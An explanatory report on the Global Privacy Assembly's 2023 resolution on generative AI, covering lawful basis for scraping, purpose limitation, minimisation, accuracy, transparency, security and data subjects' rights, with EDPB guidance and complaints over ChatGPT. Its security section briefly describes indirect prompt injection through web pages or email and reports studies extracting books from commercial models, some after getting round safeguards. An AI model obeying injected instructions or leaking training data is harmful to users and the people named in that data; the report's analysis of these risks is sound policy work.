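# The Global Privacy Assembly's 2023 Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems

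## What is the resolution, who wrote it, and is it binding?

The Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems is a ten-page statement by the world's data protection authorities on how privacy rules apply to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound after training on very large collections of data. The authorities adopted it on 20 October 2023 in Bermuda, at the annual meeting of the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), their worldwide forum. It does not bind companies or change any law. It contains nine principles for those who build, sell and use such systems, followed by ten commitments and calls, most of them about the authorities' own work.

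A data protection authority is a public body that supervises and enforces privacy law in its jurisdiction, such as the CNIL in France or the Information Commissioner's Office in the United Kingdom. These bodies protect personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. Personal data includes a name on a web page that a developer copies into a training set, and a false statement that a chatbot makes up about a real person. In the European Union, the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

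The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) addresses "developers, providers and deployers" throughout without defining any of the three terms. As these terms are ordinarily understood, a developer builds a system, a provider puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it in its own service. One company can be all three, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

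### A forum without legal powers

The GPA first met in 1979 and was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners until 2019, according to PrivCom, the Bermudian authority that hosted the 2023 meeting. CNIL's *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023) reports that the GPA then had member authorities from more than 80 countries. *GPA 2025* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries.

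The Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2020) limits membership to public bodies with a legal mandate to supervise privacy law, suitable powers and real independence. The Assembly's resolutions cannot bind anyone because it has no legal status. According to the same document, members saw "no compelling need" to incorporate the Assembly or give it such status. It also has no founding treaty, and no court oversees it. Follow-up is voluntary. Whoever submits a resolution keeps a point of contact open for a year, and members may report how they used the resolution in their own jurisdictions.

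Any force the resolution has is indirect. The regulators that wrote it have powers under their own statutes, but breaching the resolution itself carries no penalty. If the Italian authority fines a developer, for example, it does so under the GDPR. Companies can still learn from the text how the regulators who may one day investigate them understand the law. Linkomies wrote in *Global privacy commissioners adopt resolutions on AI* that GPA resolutions "bear much weight", but acknowledged that such a broad membership makes consensus hard on controversial matters.

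### From the 2018 Declaration to the 2023 draft

The Assembly had been working on AI for five years by then. In Brussels in October 2018, its members adopted the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written by the French, Italian and EU authorities. It has six guiding principles: fairness, accountability, transparency, responsible design, individual rights, and the reduction of bias. It also established a permanent Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence (the AI working group) to promote those principles. The declaration predates ChatGPT by four years and differs in tone from the 2023 resolution. Its preamble has a long list near the top of AI's potential benefits for medicine, farming, transport and many other fields, while the 2023 preamble has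 no comparable list.

By 2023 the CNIL and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, were co-chairing the group. In their July report, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they explained the decision to draft a resolution. The group was concerned that generative AI systems were being released to the public "often without any pre-deployment assessment". The adopted preamble repeats this concern but replaces "without any" with the milder "insufficient". The change was sensible, since developers did test their systems before release and could easily have shown it.

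The resolution also draws substantially on the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI*, a short joint text issued on 21 June 2023 by the privacy authorities of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution's preamble welcomes the statement by name.

The two texts have similar central sentences. In the G7 version, "developers and providers" should take account of privacy at every stage of a new product, from its "design" and "conception" to the way they run and manage it. They should follow privacy by design, which means building protection in from the start, and "document their choices and analyses" in a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks and the measures against them. The GPA version makes the same recommendations to "developers, providers and deployers" and covers data protection as well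 as privacy. It also puts "conception" before "design" and calls the assessment a "data protection and privacy impact assessment".

Most of the differences are cosmetic, but the addition of "deployers" is substantive. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities had said that developers and providers should help deployers comply. The GPA text gives deployers duties of their own, even if they are, for example, a hospital or a bank using someone else's model. Other passages, such as the list of individual rights and the claim that current law applies, also follow the G7 statement closely. Much of what a much larger group of countries endorsed in Bermuda was therefore wording that the G7 authorities had already agreed.

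### Sponsors, meeting and vote

The EDPS sponsored the resolution, and 19 co-sponsors joined it. Sorted by the regions that the GPA uses for its own elections, they are:

- **Europe (8):** the national authorities of France, Germany, Italy, Malta, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, that of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, and the Council of Europe, which sat in the working group as an observer
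- **The Americas (6):** the national authorities of Argentina, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay, and those of Ontario and the city of Buenos Aires
- **Asia and Oceania (3):** Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea
- **Africa and the Middle East (2):** Israel and Morocco

Nobody from sub-Saharan Africa or Oceania is on the list. Every G7 country is except the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency that has represented the country in the GPA since 2010, was a member of the working group but did not co-sponsor. This may not mean much, because the FTC gave no public reason and 23 of the 38 authorities that the GPA listed as working group members besides the two chairs did not co-sponsor either, including those of Australia, Denmark and New Zealand.

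No public record has turned up of any member voting against the resolution or abstaining. The resolution notes no dissent, and the minutes of the GPA leadership's November meeting, the Global Privacy Assembly's *78th GPA Executive Committee Agenda* (2023), mention the approval of seven resolutions without giving a vote count. This is limited evidence of unanimity, because an authority with doubts could have stayed quiet without leaving a record. Under the Global Privacy Assembly's rules, members decide by consensus where they can and otherwise by a majority of votes cast, with one vote per country. Abstentions do not count as votes, and dissent is recorded only if a member asks for it. The amendment history in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) confirms that these provisions were the same in 2023. For the 2025 resolutions, by contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum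 found an FTC abstention in the public documents.

Members voted on the resolution in the closed session, the part of the annual meeting that only members and observers may attend. The agenda in the host's report, Global Privacy Assembly (2023), allots 45 minutes in total to the seven resolutions, which suggests that the members had settled their differences beforehand. The rules normally require drafts eight weeks ahead so that every member can see them and propose amendments. The other six resolutions dealt with health data, global standards, a document library, gender, an award and AI in employment.

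About 330 people attended the meeting in Bermuda from 15 to 20 October. On 16 October, in the public part, OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, sat on a panel about AI and emerging technologies with Philippe Dufresne, the Canadian privacy commissioner, and Guido Scorza of the Italian data protection authority, which had temporarily suspended ChatGPT in Italy that spring.

The host also took money from 16 sponsors, including Apple, Google, Meta and TikTok. The director of the Spanish authority afterwards wrote to the Executive Committee to object that some of the technology companies that sponsor GPA meetings were under investigation by the authorities, and that this could compromise the Assembly's legitimacy. Nothing in the record connects a sponsor to the wording of the resolution.

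### How the text is built and how to read it

The document has four parts. Fourteen recitals form the preamble, where the authorities state their worries and list the earlier texts on which they draw. Five general statements follow, including the sentence borrowed from the G7. The nine principles take up most of the pages:

1. **Lawful basis for processing:** a ground in law, such as consent, for each use of personal data
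2. **Purpose specification and use limitation:** stated purposes, and no incompatible ones later
3. **Data minimisation:** no more personal data than the purpose needs
4. **Accuracy:** of the training data and of what the system produces
5. **Transparency:** about the data, the risks and the use of AI in decisions
6. **Security:** against attacks and misuse
7. **Privacy by design and default:** protection from the design stage on, with the protective setting as the standard one
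8. **Rights of data subjects:** among them access, correction and erasure
9. **Accountability:** the ability to prove compliance

The resolution ends with ten commitments and calls. Only two are directed at companies, calling on them to treat privacy as a fundamental right and encouraging them to train staff. In the other eight, the authorities promise to enforce privacy law against generative AI, share what they learn, coordinate their cases and consider an interim report for the following year's meeting.

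The resolution does not define "must", "shall" and "should", and it does not consistently use the first two for duties and the third for advice, as a lawyer would probably expect. The accountability principle uses both "shall" and "must" for what is really one duty. Under data minimisation, companies "should" limit the personal data they collect, although the GDPR makes this a plain obligation. Under the seventh principle, companies "should" carry out an impact assessment, but under the third they "must" have one before they train on personal data. Because the resolution is non-binding, even "must" creates no duty and only shows how strongly the authorities feel. Whether a legal duty exists depends on the law of the country concerned.

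Two qualifiers matter more than the verbs because they let authorities with very different statutes sign one text. Companies must identify a legal basis at the outset "where required under relevant legislation", and individuals can exercise their rights "where provided by law". European law has a closed list of lawful bases, and a company's use of data must fit one of them. Canada's commissioners refer instead to "legal authority and consent". The qualifier lets each authority read the principle as a description of its own law, but it also means the principle requires less where local law is weak.

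### Does existing law already apply?

The rest of the resolution depends on a point in its preamble, where the authorities recall that current laws, including privacy laws, "apply to generative AI products and services", even as countries continue to write AI-specific laws.

They had a practical reason to insist on this. In October 2023 hardly any country had an AI statute, so an authority that wanted to act against a chatbot developer had only privacy law to use. The EU's AI Act did not appear in the official journal until July 2024, and that autumn the Global Privacy Assembly working group's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members on generative* (2024) still said that only a few jurisdictions had adopted or were developing such rules. Institutional ambition may also have played a part, though that would not make the regulators' claim wrong. *Missed opportunity*, the law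 firm Bird & Bird's comment on German guidance of 2024, describes privacy regulators as positioning themselves to keep a leading role in AI regulation.

The claim holds up well as a statement about scope. Most privacy laws cover the handling of personal data whatever the technology, and nobody has offered a good reason to exempt the training of language models. Authorities had also acted on this view before the Bermuda meeting. In June 2023 the Japanese commission issued a notice to OpenAI under Japan's ordinary privacy act, with instructions on sensitive data and on stating its purposes in Japanese. Fazlioglu recounts in *How privacy and data protection laws apply to AI* that the FTC and three other American agencies declared in April 2023 that their existing legal authorities apply to automated systems. Disagreement on this point is therefore unlikely to explain why the FTC did not co-sponsor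 the resolution.

The claim that existing law applies has two limits. First, it depends on what law a country has, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no federal privacy law, as Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *Privacy regulators in 61 countries back enforcement against AI deepfakes*. The second and harder problem is working out what the law requires. Fazlioglu found no consensus on that, and cites the law professor Daniel Solove, who argues that existing privacy laws are badly designed for the problems AI raises, partly because they rely so heavily on individuals to manage their own data. According to the Global Privacy Assembly report, the working group's members have found that organisations often struggle to see how existing law fits new technologies, and that the lack of clear legislation makes this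 harder.

The resolution also goes beyond existing law in places, although it is presented as a reminder of that law. The clearest case is the first principle, which says developers must establish that their systems are "both legal and safe" before launch. Few privacy laws contain anything like the safety requirement. Under the GDPR, a company must assess a high-risk use of data in advance and consult the authority if it cannot reduce the risk, but it need not prove that its product is safe. That requirement comes from product regulation, and the EU included it in the AI Act through conformity assessments for high-risk systems. The resolution also doesn't define "safe". A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice without processing anyone's personal data is surely unsafe, but a data protection authority has no power over it.

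## What does it ask of those who collect personal data and train models on it?

The first four principles cover personal data from the moment a developer copies it until a chatbot's answer reaches a user.

### Lawful basis: public data is not free to use

The first principle rules out the argument that anything on the open web is free to use. A system must have a legal basis "even when personal data is publicly accessible". Where local law requires such a basis, developers, providers and deployers alike "must" identify it at the outset for four things:

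- collecting the data from which they develop the system
- the datasets for training, validation (tuning the model during development) and testing
- people's interactions with the system
- the content that the system generates

The split is useful because the answers can differ. Necz, in *The importance of the new GPA resolution on generative AI systems*, expects that a company can often rely on a contract or consent for its registered users. For people who never signed up, it will need another basis, perhaps legitimate interest. Generated content is the hardest of the four, because it is hard to see which basis could cover a chatbot's answer that falsely accuses a real person of a crime, and the resolution doesn't suggest one.

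The authorities also did not specify which legal basis would make web scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk, lawful. In the preamble they object to the "indiscriminate collection" of public data without legal authority, so they evidently thought some scraping was unlawful.

In the EU, a private company has few legal grounds for scraping personal data to train models. It has no contract with the people named on the pages, and it cannot ask millions of strangers for consent. That leaves legitimate interest, which requires weighing the company's interest in the data against the rights of the people concerned. If legitimate interest fails too, most of this scraping is unlawful.

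### The dispute over legitimate interest

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, considered the question because the Irish authority asked it to. The national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test, and a developer has to pass every step. It neither approves nor forbids training on scraped data.

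The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. Most will meet this requirement, since the board gives building a chatbot to assist users as an example of an acceptable interest. The developer then has to show that it needs personal data for this purpose. If it could achieve the same goal just as well without personal data, the use is not necessary and fails the test. Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses.

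Much of this balancing depends on what those people could reasonably expect. The board would look at whether the data was public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether the person has any link to the developer, and whether they know that the data is online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people could reasonably expect it.

A developer that seems likely to lose can add safeguards. It can skip websites that object to scraping, replace real names with fake ones, wait between collection and training so that people have time to exercise their rights, or offer an unconditional opt-out. It gets no credit for measures that the GDPR already requires, such as data minimisation, so some filtering will not count.

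Critics of legitimate interest can use the same test. Scraping affects people who have no dealings with the developer and mostly don't know about it, so they can hardly have expected it. European law gives them a right to object, but that right is of little use to people who don't know they are in the dataset. The EDPB itself cites a 2023 judgment against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing and what users could expect. Those users dealt with Meta directly, unlike the people whose data is scraped.

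A developer can counter that it does not want to know anything about the individuals and uses their pages mainly to learn how language works. This is reasonable as a description of the typical effect on one person, but the argument is weaker if the model can repeat what it learned about that person.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) keeps the three steps and adds practical advice. *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, concludes that the draft makes legitimate interest the most likely basis for scraping and effectively rules out consent. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, by the law firm Reed Smith, interprets the draft to mean that developers are much more likely to pass if they filter their data, publish lists of the sites they scrape and offer opt-outs. The American privacy group EPIC asked the EDPB to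 go further.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) makes a more basic objection. The board concedes that a company may not know what data it has scraped and that a model cannot easily unlearn it, but does not always adjust its requirements to match. This is a good objection, because nobody can properly weigh the effect of using data without knowing what the data is.

Using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, requires a separate exemption as well as a lawful basis. For sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally, the draft cites the Court of Justice's ruling in *GC and Others*. Developers may be able to rely on its reasoning if they take measures against collecting and spreading such data, but they have to check this case by case.

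The 2024 opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data and another company deploys it, authorities should ask whether that company properly checked where the model came from. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity, but the board set a strict test. The likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining such data through ordinary queries, must be insignificant.

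### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may settle part of this dispute by changing the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its Article 88c would allow companies to use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest.

The member states at first explicitly opposed the new article in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported that the idea was back in the draft of 21 May. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the provision as Article 88bis.

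Under the omnibus, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI without asking for consent, but the balancing test would remain. People could object regardless of which lawful basis the company used. Training data could contain sensitive data only as an incidental leftover. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's output and away from third parties.

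The Austrian campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), describes the same text as making AI uses of personal data automatically lawful, including data that people typed into social media decades ago. That description goes too far if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen reports. But noyb correctly points out that the right to object already exists, so restating it adds little protection. Writing AI into the GDPR would probably also affect the balancing, because a court would find it harder to rule that a developer's interest is too weak when the statute singles it out.

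None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027. The three institutions can then negotiate. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Rudl reports that Germany voted against in the Council, while noyb lists it among the supporters.

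If the EU does relax its rules, the resolution's first principle will relax with them, since it defers to local law.

### Purpose limitation, and a ban that goes further

Under the second principle, companies "shall" use personal data only for specific, explicit and legitimate purposes. They may not use it later for incompatible purposes or beyond the "reasonable expectations" of the people concerned. Making those expectations a limit in their own right is stricter than the EDPB's test, which treats them as one factor among several.

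Purpose limitation is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer cannot list everything that people will do with it. Necz considers it uncertain how the principle applies to systems that gather data from across the web. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB expects some detail even at an early stage. A developer should be able to state what type of model it is building, what it expects the model to do, and whether it plans to sell the model or keep it for internal use. That is workable, though a description such as "a commercial chatbot that answers questions" would still allow many uses.

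The principle also contains a ban that has little to do with purposes. Companies "must" neither develop nor operate generative AI if its use is illegal or has "considerable potential" to lead to unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment. Read literally, this could cover any capable chatbot, since an employer can use one to reject job applicants with foreign names. The authorities probably had narrower cases in mind, because they single out significant violations of fundamental rights and systems that help to make decisions about people. Still, a data protection authority would struggle to enforce the ban because the resolution does not define "unethical", whereas the EU's AI Act lists the practices it prohibits.

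A final sentence on purposes is only advice and is hard to follow. Companies "should" evaluate ethical, legal, social and technical compatibility with the original purpose of the data collection, but the sentence omits what they should compare with that purpose, which is presumably the new use.

A recent Irish case illustrates the main rule. AI agents carry out tasks for a user, such as sorting email, which may require access to the user's private messages. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train their models on data from such messages. After talks with the Irish regulator, they committed not to. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR.

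The regulator did not cite the resolution or say which GDPR rule the companies would have broken, but purpose limitation is an obvious candidate. Someone who connects an agent to their mailbox wants help with their mail, and training a model is a different purpose. The people who wrote to that user probably do not know the agent exists.

The case is a limited precedent. The Data Protection Commission did not name any companies, and it published commitments rather than a formal decision that a court could review. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, which makes sense only if it expects companies to keep training on other personal data.

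### Data minimisation, and energy

The third principle uses only "should" for collecting, sharing, combining and keeping personal data, and advises against collecting it indiscriminately. The rule for training is stricter because a system may reproduce its training data. Companies must do an impact assessment, and the system must have a purpose that requires the personal data. Read literally, the third principle would let a developer crawl the web first and do the assessment afterwards, although the seventh principle calls for an assessment at every stage.

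How strict this principle is depends on how one reads "required". If the purpose is a chatbot that can discuss anything, a developer can argue that all data is required. But if a piece of data is required only when the chatbot would be worse without it, almost no personal data qualifies, since a particular dentist's mobile number, for example, makes no difference. The second reading is closer to the EDPB's necessity step and seems better, because under the first the principle would have no effect on the systems that take in the most data.

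The EDPB's draft guidelines give concrete steps for minimisation. Before collecting anything, a developer should consider using synthetic (artificially generated) data and set precise criteria for what it will collect. It should leave out websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data and those that clearly oppose scraping. After collection, it can filter out details with a recognisable format, such as email addresses, and anonymise or replace others. The board also distinguishes targeted scraping from using a crawler that follows every link it finds. Using such a crawler is hard to reconcile with the resolution's advice against indiscriminate collection.

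The same principle says companies "should aim to support environmental objectives" by setting computational targets that reduce energy use, through less data, more efficient methods and model designs that rely less on ever-larger datasets. This is the weakest wording in the four principles, and energy use is not normally a data protection matter. It is also only loosely linked to data minimisation, since training on fewer weather reports can save energy without protecting anyone's privacy, and deleting every phone number from a dataset would not noticeably reduce electricity use.

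### Accuracy, and the conflict with minimisation

According to the fourth principle, it is "paramount" that companies rely on accurate, reliable and representative data. They "must" review and filter the data to exclude false or misleading information. This goes further than data protection law, where accuracy usually concerns only personal data. Excluding all such information is impossible at the scale of the web, and not obviously desirable, since a chatbot trained without any conspiracy theories may be worse at answering questions about them. The EDPB's draft guidelines more modestly advise companies to scrape reliable sources, record when they collected the data and validate it before training.

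The authorities acknowledge that even a system trained on representative, high-quality data may produce false information, including about people, commonly called "hallucinations". Their remedies are less strict than the filtering duty. Companies "should" record the sources of their datasets and filter both inputs and outputs, and it is "essential" that they cooperate after launch to monitor the system's answers and adjust it. The eighth principle covers whether a person can have a false answer corrected.

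Developers "must" also avoid making unsupported or premature claims about accuracy. A regulator could check this fairly easily by asking for the test results behind an advertisement. Oddly, the requirement covers only developers, although a provider that sells someone else's model has just as much reason to exaggerate.

The resolution's demand for representative data is in tension with its demand for less data. If a developer leaves out social media and discussion forums because they are full of personal data, it loses much of the slang, dialect and everyday experience on the web. Its model will then handle the language of newspapers and public offices better than informal language. The two demands appear in neighbouring principles, but the resolution includes no rule for choosing between them.

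For ordinary training text, the conflict is smaller than it looks, because training depends more on varied language than on the writers' identities. A developer can keep a forum post and replace the names in it. The EDPB considers this kind of replacement particularly suitable for language models. But a post about a rare illness in a small village can still identify its author after the names are replaced.

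The conflict is more serious when a developer tests for discrimination. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, the developer may need to know people's ethnicity, which is sensitive data. The EDPB's 2024 opinion allows developers to use personal data to counter bias and errors if they state this purpose clearly and cannot achieve it with synthetic or anonymous data. That is sensible, but the opinion does not bind anyone outside Europe.

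### A worked example

All figures in this example are invented. A developer crawls 10 million web pages containing 6 million personal details, such as phone numbers, home addresses and diagnoses. Its filter misses 4% of the details on English pages and 10% on pages in other languages, because the engineers tuned it mostly on English. The developer trains a chatbot on the filtered pages and, after launch, saves users' chats, which contain another 160,000 details. It runs a filter that misses 5% of those details, then trains the next version on the filtered chats.

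| Source | Details before filtering | Share missed | Details left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in English | 5,000,000 | 4% | 200,000 |
| Web pages in other languages | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Chat logs | 160,000 | 5% | 8,000 |
| Total | 6,160,000 | 5% | 308,000 |

The developer needs a lawful basis for all 6 million personal details on the web pages, not only the 300,000 left after filtering, because copying them is already a use of personal data. In the EU, it would probably rely on legitimate interest and present the filter as a safeguard, to the extent that the filter does more than the GDPR already requires. If 1% of the remaining web details concern health, the developer also needs an exemption for 3,000 pieces of sensitive data. A contract may cover answering users' questions, but training on their chats and generating text about real people each need a separate justification.

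*Purpose.* The users wrote to the chatbot to get answers. Whether they could expect the developer to train on their chats depends largely on what the developer told them and whether they could refuse. Suppose half of the 8,000 details left in the logs are about someone else, such as a user's sister or colleague. Those people received no notice and could not opt out. The Irish statement was about private messages and does not decide this case, but its concern about third parties applies here too.

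*Minimisation.* The developer must finish an impact assessment before training, which requires measuring its miss rates on a sample. Since it tried to delete all of these details, it can hardly argue that its chatbot requires the 308,000 it missed. On a strict reading, the third principle forbids training on them, and no developer with an imperfect filter could comply. A second filter that also missed 5% would leave 15,400 details if its errors were independent of the first one's, but they probably would not be, because both are likely to miss a phone number written in an unusual way. The energy saving would be tiny either way, because at 500 words per page and five words per detail, the 5.7 million details removed from the web pages make up less than 0.6% of the text.

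*Accuracy.* The filter detects personal details, not falsehoods, so the developer still has to review the pages for false information and record where they came from. The filter also has a problem with representativeness. Pages in other languages contained a sixth of the personal details before filtering and contain a third of those that remain, so people on those pages get less protection. The developer could make the filter stricter for these languages, but that would also delete more harmless text from what is probably already the smallest part of the dataset.

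## What does it ask for openness, security, privacy by design and individual rights?

The other five principles deal with how companies explain a system, protect it and answer to the people whose data is in it.

### Transparency: the duty falls on the company that knows least

Under the fifth principle, deployers "must" give information on how, when and why personal data was used to train the system, though they are the least likely of the three to know. A bank that rents a chatbot from a model company, for example, did not collect the training data and has probably never seen a list of it.

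Before and during use, providers "must" inform deployers about a system's privacy risks and how they address them, in language that is easy to understand. But a provider could do this without revealing where the training data came from. That is covered only by a weaker provision, under which developers, providers and deployers "should" document their datasets, including the sources, the legal authority and licences, and any filtering. So the deployer must publish information that it lacks, while the developer, who has it, is only advised to document it. This looks like a drafting accident, since naming developers in the first sentence would have fixed it.

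Deployers can at least explain their own use of personal data. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Irish authority raised concerns about transparency and retention periods in the chatbot of Etsy, an online marketplace. Etsy added a link to its help centre and mentioned retention periods in its privacy policy. A company can correct such omissions quickly, without having to find out what data was scraped to train the model.

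All three "must" also tell the people affected when a system makes decisions or helps to make them. "Helps" is broad enough to cover a chatbot that summarises job applications for a recruiter. That seems right, because a bad summary can lose someone an interview. In practice only the employer can give this notice, since the developer does not know who applied.

### Security: two attacks and two kinds of misuse

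All three actors "must" put effective security measures in place, especially for systems with access to external data. The authorities name two attacks, indirect prompt injection and model inversion. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the system will read while working for someone else, and the system follows them. The resolution uses "model inversion" to mean recovering personal data from a model trained on it, which researchers usually call extraction.

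The resolution's remark about external data is still relevant. The AI agents discussed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's December 2026 statement can read a user's email, so anyone who can email that user can give the agent text to read.

The resolution uses the weaker "should" for misuse, and its examples are deepfakes and phishing. Deepfakes are artificial images, recordings or videos that show real people doing or saying things they never did. In phishing, a fraudster poses as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. The authorities want companies to give priority to the "root cause" of these risks but do not identify it. For phishing, the root cause is presumably the system's ability to write convincing messages, which no developer will remove.

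### How much training data comes back out?

Some of the most striking recent evidence on extraction concerns books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to recover eleven books still in copyright and counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best results were:

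| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of their other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies. The researchers also mostly chose books that an earlier study had recovered from another model.

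A bestseller is on the web in many copies and quotations, while a private address may appear there once, so the study does not show that a chatbot can recite most people's addresses. OpenAI similarly explains in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* that answers may include personal information about people whose details appear online multiple times. But the study suggests that some safeguards fall short of the sixth principle's demand for "effective" measures, because those on three of the four products did not stop someone from copying out most of a novel. The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days, after which their method still worked on some of the systems. A 2025 GPA resolution, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, mentions both detecting and preventing extraction attempts.

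Chatbots also copy text when nobody is attacking them. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and found that 8–15% of their text matched strings of at least 50 characters on the web. Many such strings are stock phrases. Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained a match of 1,000.

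A model can reproduce a short piece of text without having memorised it, and personal data is often short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages it had never seen. When they asked for the next ten tokens (words or parts of words), the model correctly completed unseen passages about 24% as often as those from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was prediction. Similarly, a chatbot that gives someone's correct work email address may have memorised it or may have followed the employer's usual pattern. The developer needs to know which, even if the person may not care, because deleting a record does not stop the model from guessing the address correctly.

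There is no agreed figure for how much of their training data language models memorise. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. That hundredfold range makes it hard for a regulator to set a numerical limit.

### Privacy by design: assess early, and again after each big change

The seventh principle calls for an impact assessment "at every stage" of a system's life cycle and treats any major change of function as a new stage. The authorities had in mind text chatbots that start to accept images or sound. Giving a chatbot access to a user's mailbox would surely count as a major change too.

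This goes beyond the GDPR, which requires an assessment only if a planned use of data is likely to result in a high risk to people, according to the glossary of the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The difference matters more for small deployers, since a developer that trains a large model on scraped data would almost certainly need an assessment under the GDPR anyway. A museum whose chatbot gives opening hours probably would not, but under the resolution it should do one before launch and another when the chatbot starts selling tickets. The authorities would probably not insist on that much paperwork for so little risk, because the same principle also recommends a "risk-oriented approach".

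The third principle's stricter "must" for the assessment before training makes sense, whether or not the authorities intended the difference. It is harder for a developer to remove data from a trained model than for a deployer to switch off a feature that turns out badly.

Tying the duty to changes of function leaves a gap. If a provider replaces the model behind a chatbot with a newer one, the chatbot may behave quite differently while its functions stay the same. The deployer may not know about the switch.

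The EDPS, which sponsored the resolution, has since applied similar ideas to the EU's own institutions. Its guidance, *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), gives practical advice without prescribing particular technical measures. According to the National Law Review's summary, it calls for a full impact assessment before an institution deploys a new generative AI system. The Irish authority prefers to talk to companies before launch, so that a product can be changed before it contains anyone's data. It describes this voluntary process as a quasi-regulatory sandbox.

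The principle also favours "strong" privacy-protective defaults and controls that people can easily use. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company may train its models on what ChatGPT users type or upload unless they opt out. Under a protective default, it would not do so until the user agreed. OpenAI could answer that it offers a control and explains how to use it, and that the authorities wrote only that companies "should" favour protective approaches. The first point is weak because a setting that people have to find and change does not provide privacy by default.

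### Individual rights, mostly "where provided by law"

Under the eighth principle, companies "must" ensure people's right to be informed about the collection and use of their data, with no exception for local law. The other four rights apply only "where provided by law": access to one's data, rectification (correction), erasure, and protection from automated decisions with a significant effect.

The unqualified right is very hard to honour for scraped data, because a developer cannot write to everyone named on millions of web pages. Even the GDPR excuses companies from notifying people individually if the data came from another source and notifying them would take disproportionate effort. A public notice is the realistic substitute, though few people will look for one.

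The resolution's wording on automated decisions is broader than the GDPR's. The GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the resolution leaves that word out, so one could read it to cover a loan refusal that a clerk signs without checking. However, the resolution refers to local law, so the GDPR's rule still applies to European companies. The GPA did not address what counts as meaningful human oversight until a separate resolution in 2025.

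### A case: correcting a falsehood about a named person

Suppose a chatbot tells its users that a certain man is a murderer. He is not, and he asks the company to correct it.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him in Norway, it answered that he had killed two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but the answer included his real home town and the right number of sons. He wrote to OpenAI and got what noyb describes as a template answer. noyb then asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) so that it would be accurate about him. It also suggested a fine.

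An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. OpenAI had told him that it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date.

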